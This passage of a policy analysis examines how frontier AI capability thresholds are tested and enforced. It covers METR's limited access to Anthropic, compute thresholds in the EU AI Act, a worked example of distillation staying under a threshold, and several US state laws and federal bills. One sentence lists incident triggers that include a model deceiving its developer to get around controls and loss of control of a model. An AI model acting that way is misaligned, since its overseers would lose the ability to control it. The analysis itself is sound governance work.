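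METR had much more access this time, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The additional evidence didn't settle the matter for METR either, because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

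### Who should do the testing

The developer doesn't have to be the one who tests its models. The table compares it with three alternatives.

| Verifier | Access | Independence | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | Weak, because it may lose freedom if it finds a crossing | Knows the model best, but may know little about weapons |
| An evaluator the developer hires or invites | Whatever the developer allows | Partial, because the developer can end the arrangement | Strong in testing, but often short of staff |
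| A government tester | Whatever the law requires or the developer volunteers | Separate from the company, but open to political pressure | Can draw on secret knowledge of weapons, but may struggle to hire AI researchers |
| A standing panel | Usually other people's results, unless its terms provide more | Strong if members serve fixed terms and the developer can't replace them | Broad, but part-time and without a laboratory |

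METR's work shows how much an invited evaluator depends on the access a company grants. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other material. For its test of Mythos 5, METR used the model remotely and got a little additional information, and in October 2026 the reviewers had only a report. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic began that month to give six METR staff company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, but the redactions in November show that it can still keep much of the evidence private.

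Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR for conflicts of interest.

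These ties haven't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. Before its two autumn reviews, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. The objection about authority is stronger, because Anthropic was free to carry on after each of these reviews.

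A law could give a government tester that authority. The tester could also use weapons knowledge that no company should hold to check whether a model has crossed a biological threshold. But legal authority doesn't guarantee action, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors showed. A standing panel would be better placed to make an unpopular decision, but it may have nothing to decide until somebody brings it a case, like the panel OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on.

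The testers could divide the work according to these strengths. The developer could run the full set of tests, since it has the computing power and knows how to get the best from its model. Embedded evaluators could watch, repeat a sample of those tests and add their own, while government specialists could handle the weapons questions. The panel would then declare whether the model had crossed the threshold, and any of the testers could ask it to open a case. This would cost more and take longer than self-testing, so it makes most sense for thresholds where a wrong answer would be hard to undo.

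Independent evaluators also need a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute. A claim such as "This model completes fewer than 5 of these 100 tasks in ten attempts each, with these tools and this budget" is easier to refute than "The risk is low", and a developer could publish it before the evaluators begin. The agreement should also prevent the developer from withdrawing the evaluators' access before they finish checking.

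## AI laws and bills with thresholds

A law could give outside testers the authority that METR lacks, but lawmakers first have to decide which models it would cover. Most have chosen the amount of computation used to train a model as a stand-in for its capabilities, avoiding disputed capability tests.

### The EU AI Act

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 operations (simple calculations such as additions) to train it. Systemic risk means, roughly, danger on a scale that could affect the whole EU.

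The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. When notifying the Commission, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject that argument. The threshold therefore places the burden of proof on the developer, while still letting the Commission use its judgment about the model.

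The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, based on criteria such as its test results, size and number of users. A panel of independent scientists can prompt this with a formal alert. Unlike the panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on, this panel can raise a case itself, though the Commission still decides. A developer that objects to a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

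Once a model counts as a systemic risk, its developer must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Developers can show they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025, under which they define tiers of risk by capability. Much of what a developer must do therefore depends on its model's capabilities, even though compute determines whether these duties apply.

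The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or have outside experts test it, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

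The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. This is much faster than passing a new law. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for changing the threshold.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

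Developers have to reserve chips before a training run, so they know in advance roughly how much computation it will take. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and the developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. An inspector could check the total against the data centre's records without knowing anything about biology or hacking.

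A law can apply a compute threshold before training begins, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. By then, the developer has spent the money to train it and somebody may have stolen the weights. Compute thresholds also spare most companies and universities, which can't afford such large training runs.

American lawmakers mostly set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models above that amount. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the order lowered the threshold to 10^23, because a small specialised model could be dangerous. President Trump revoked the order and its thresholds in January 2025, which he could do without Congress.

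### How compute drifts from capability

Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer at the end of 2026 could match a model trained with 10^25 operations at the end of 2023 using about 4.4 × 10^23 operations, or about one twenty-third as many.

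Developers are also spending more on computing, so a growing number of ordinary models pass 10^25. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models by June 2025. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more models that are no longer remarkable and misses more small models that can do what only the largest could do before.

Training-compute thresholds also don't count computation at the time of use. Letting a finished model reason for hours or running many copies of it on the same task can make it much more capable, so a model below the threshold may be more dangerous in the hands of someone with a large budget.

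A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. This invented example shows how distillation could keep a model under the EU's threshold. Training takes about six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a short piece of text). A developer plans a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, which would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations. It changes the plan as follows.

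| Step | Operations (× 10^24) | Counts toward the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Train on 12 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion | 7.2 | Yes |
| Have a rival's model write 500 billion tokens of worked solutions | 1.0 | Probably |
| Train on those solutions | 0.3 | Yes |
| Further training by trial and error | 1.0 | Yes |
| **Total** | **9.5** | **Below 10** |
| Original training of the rival's model | 200 | Probably not |

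The Act's preamble counts computation used to generate artificial training data, but it doesn't mention the training of the model that produced the data. The developer ends up 5 percent below the threshold, and its model may be better than the one it first planned because it learns from the output of a rival's model that took 200 × 10^24 operations to train.

The developer may have chosen this plan only because it was cheaper, not to stay below the threshold. The Commission could still designate the model, but it would first have to notice it. It would help if developers also had to notify the Commission of models somewhat below the threshold, say above 5 × 10^24 operations, and name any stronger models whose outputs they had used.

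The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model (one of the most advanced) if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That closes one gap in coverage, but to apply the rule, a regulator would need to find out where a model's training data came from.

### Rules for companies instead of models

The main alternative is to regulate the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest a trigger such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development, which appears in a company's accounts. Many of the risks depend on how a company behaves, including how it protects its weights and what it lets unreleased models do. A company-based rule can cover all of this, and the company can't escape it by keeping one model slightly below a threshold.

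The rule's weakness is that a small company can have a dangerous model. A start-up that spends $50 million on a distilled model may have no obligations under it, while a large company pays for audits of models that can do little harm.

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, defined a "large frontier developer" as a company with both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months, according to PolicyRisk. Spending alone would be a better trigger. The definition would exclude a laboratory that spent $5 billion on a powerful model but had no revenue because it used the model only for its own research, although secret internal use is among the things that worry people most.

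Lawmakers can also combine the two approaches by covering any company that spends more than a set amount, plus any model that passes a compute threshold or that a regulator designates. The spending rule would cover internal use by big developers, and designation could cover an unusual small developer.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow on 1 January 2027. After New York's legislature passed its bill, the governor negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's law.

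| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Company threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | The same |
| Main duty to publish | A safety framework | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
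| Power to stop a model | None | None |

Under SB 53, a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has a capability that could cause a catastrophe. The state leaves that threshold to the developer. It can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer can rewrite the framework, even to weaken its promises, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

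The legislature's original version of RAISE would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, partly because it covered only the largest models and could have given the public a false sense of security. The same criticism applies to SB 53's compute threshold, but a law that mainly requires reports does less damage when it misses a model.

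CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, despite the US government's opposition to state rules. Publication lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises, and it gives more information to a government that later wants to intervene. However, neither state law gives an official the power to stop a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself has reported to be dangerous.

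### Three proposals in Congress

During 2026, Congress moved from proposals that would make AI development more visible toward proposals that would control it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have required large developers to publish frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed auditors. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* called it a "visibility" bill because a developer could still release its model after a bad audit.

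By July, Trahan and Obernolte had added a power to stop a model and renamed the bill the FRONTIER Act. Trahan revised it in November without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act soon afterwards, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. SAFE is the only bipartisan proposal of the three, because Maloy is a Republican.

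*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off control | Evidence of imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | A developer wants to release an advanced model | A model fails the government's standards or seems unacceptably dangerous |
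| Who tests | Licensed independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary (July version) | The new regulator | The Commerce Secretary |
| If the government does nothing | The developer may release the model | The developer may not release it | The developer may release it if it meets the standards |

The July version of FRONTIER has the most detailed public rules for an emergency. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's training, release or internal use until the risk had passed. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the developer could ask for a fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of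 imminent catastrophic risk.

MONITOR reverses the burden of proof by requiring approval before release, which would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. If the evidence left an even chance that a model was dangerous, the Secretary might well be unable to justify an order under FRONTIER, while the regulator under MONITOR could withhold approval until it had better evidence.

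SAFE would allow testing before a model's internal use as well as before its release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, whether or not anyone had measured the models' capabilities. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or inputs such as computing power, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce, since experts still disagree about how fast capabilities are growing.

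The proposals also differ on when the government would gain its powers. Under SAFE, the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If SAFE became law on 1 January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. The July version of FRONTIER gave its new office 180 days to write its main rules, so with the same enactment date it would have until the end of June 2027. Under a licensing law such as MONITOR, developers could release models without approval until the licensing requirement began, so a long gap between passage and the first licences would encourage them to rush releases.

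FRONTIER's list of incidents is usefully drafted. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July version had four triggers for an incident report, three of which required no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and loss of control of a model. Most of the equivalent triggers in SB 53 require someone to have been killed or injured, so they give warning too late, as triggers based on a bank's reported capital do.

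None of the three proposals was law on 4 December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the July FRONTIER bill as still in committee, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the current term ends in early January. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation. Meanwhile, without a new law, a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

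### Amodei's waiting period

In the November 2026 essay announcing Anthropic's delay in training, Dario Amodei proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause. His most unusual idea is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

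The wait would give people time to study a model before it speeds up work on its successor. It would not require proof that the model was dangerous, but someone would have to define "much stronger".

Training compute would be the easiest measure, but it would miss improvements that come from better algorithms. Test scores measure capability more directly, but many tests no longer distinguish the best models. A developer could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If the wait applied to a model trained with at least three times the effective compute of the one before, three models in a row, each with 1.5 times as much as the last, could increase effective compute about 3.4 times without any wait. The law should therefore compare each model with the last one that went through the wait.

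If small and large advances both trigger a 90-day wait, a developer will save up its improvements and make one large jump, which is harder to study safely. The wait could instead range from two weeks for a minor update to 90 days for a major one.

A simpler rule would make every new model wait unless an outside evaluator agreed that it was only slightly better than the last. The developer would have to show that its model was not much stronger, and disagreement among experts would delay the model's use in research rather than allow it. Anthropic's 14-day rule already applies to each new frontier model.

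The wait could slow research considerably. If a developer has a new model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep each model out of research for a third to half of its time as the developer's newest. The wait would matter less if older models could do most of the same work.

The law would also have to set a default for the last day of the wait. If the wait ends automatically, evaluators who have found something worrying must persuade an official to act by then. The Iran snapback suggests a different default, where the wait continues unless the regulator votes to end it. This would be safer, but it would turn a short delay into a licensing system, which Amodei may not intend.

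### Capture, false alarms and slow agencies

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Critics usually argue that large companies welcome expensive rules because small rivals can't afford to comply. High thresholds weaken this argument, since start-ups below them have no new duties. Capture is more plausible when companies help draft the powers a government would use against them.

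A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A judge in Washington would have had to order the block.

SB 53 uses the same two figures to define a catastrophic risk, but only to decide which risks developers must plan for. Anthropic's draft made them a condition for stopping a model and added the word "imminent". If a model could coach a novice through making a biological weapon, hundreds of people might be at risk, but the government would probably not know of anyone about to try. A court could reasonably find no imminent threat until it was too late to do much about it.

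*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Amodei's November plan came a month later.

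OpenAI proposed its own federal framework in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the framework would have turned state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE into federal law and then barred states from making their own rules. Developers would not have to meet different requirements in different states, but any mistake in the federal law would be harder to correct because states could no longer add stronger rules. In a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition including the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked Congress to let the government set binding standards and leave states free to go further.

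Companies know things about their models that legislators don't, so a rule isn't bad just because a company supports it. A reasonable test is whether the rule would let the government stop the company that proposed it, over that company's objections. Anthropic's October draft did poorly by this test. Amodei's later plan might do better, depending on how much evidence an official would need before blocking a training run.

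False alarms are a stronger objection to MONITOR than to FRONTIER. MONITOR's licence requirement delays every covered release, even harmless ones, and a cautious official may be slow to approve anything. One remedy is a deadline by which the regulator must either approve a model or give written reasons for refusing. An order under FRONTIER would affect only one developer at a time, and the developer could quickly challenge it in court, but FRONTIER is more likely to miss a dangerous model.

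The regulators may also be too slow. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the duties the July bill gave its new office, including licensing auditors, reviewing risk reports, collecting fees and advising the Secretary on emergency orders. The rules for all these duties were due within the same 180 days. The office would have to compete with AI companies for experts, and the new team supervising Silicon Valley Bank took more than a year to reach full staffing.

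In questions and answers about the June draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), FRONTIER's sponsors answered that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes such verifiers, makes a similar case in a statement published by Capitol Releases. He expects even perfect rules to fail if lawmakers freeze them, and prefers competing verifiers who are accountable for results.

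Private verifiers could probably hire faster than an agency, but a verifier that is chosen and paid by the developer has an incentive to be lenient so that it keeps the business. The July bill partly addressed this by having the government license the verifiers and GAO report every year on whether they remained independent. Having a regulator assign verifiers to developers would reduce the incentive further while keeping the private staff. SAFE avoids the problem by using government evaluators, but the agency would have to recruit them itself.

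### Who could change or waive the rules

| Law or proposal | Who could change the threshold | Who could decline to use the power |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the Parliament or governments object | The Commission, by accepting a developer's rebuttal or its promise to reduce the risk |
| SB 53 | California's legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency from 2027 | The attorney general, by not suing |
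| RAISE Act | New York's legislature | The attorney general, by not suing |
| FRONTIER (July version) | The official in charge could raise it, and Congress could change it either way | The Commerce Secretary, by not issuing an order |
| MONITOR | Congress | The regulator, by approving the release |
| SAFE AI | Congress, though the regulator would set the safety standards | The Commerce Secretary, by not blocking a release |

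According to PolicyRisk, the official in charge under the July FRONTIER bill could raise the thresholds by rule, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. Because of that delay, a developer could not get a threshold raised just before releasing a model. But as algorithms improve, dangerous models will need less computation, so there may be more reason to lower a compute threshold than to raise it. If the official can only raise it, Congress would have to act each time it needed to be lowered.

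SAFE's sponsors intend its rules to change with the technology. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Flexible standards can be updated as the evidence changes, but a new administration could also loosen them without a vote in Congress. Letting states keep stronger rules gives some protection against this.

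Most of the waivers in the table consist of doing nothing. Under the July FRONTIER bill, the Secretary would have to send Congress every emergency order and to report twice a year on the use of the power, but a decision to ignore a warning could leave no such record. Banking regulators, by contrast, must give written reasons for keeping a critically undercapitalised bank open. An AI law could similarly require the Secretary to publish an explanation within, say, ten days whenever a licensed verifier recommends stopping a model and the Secretary decides not to.
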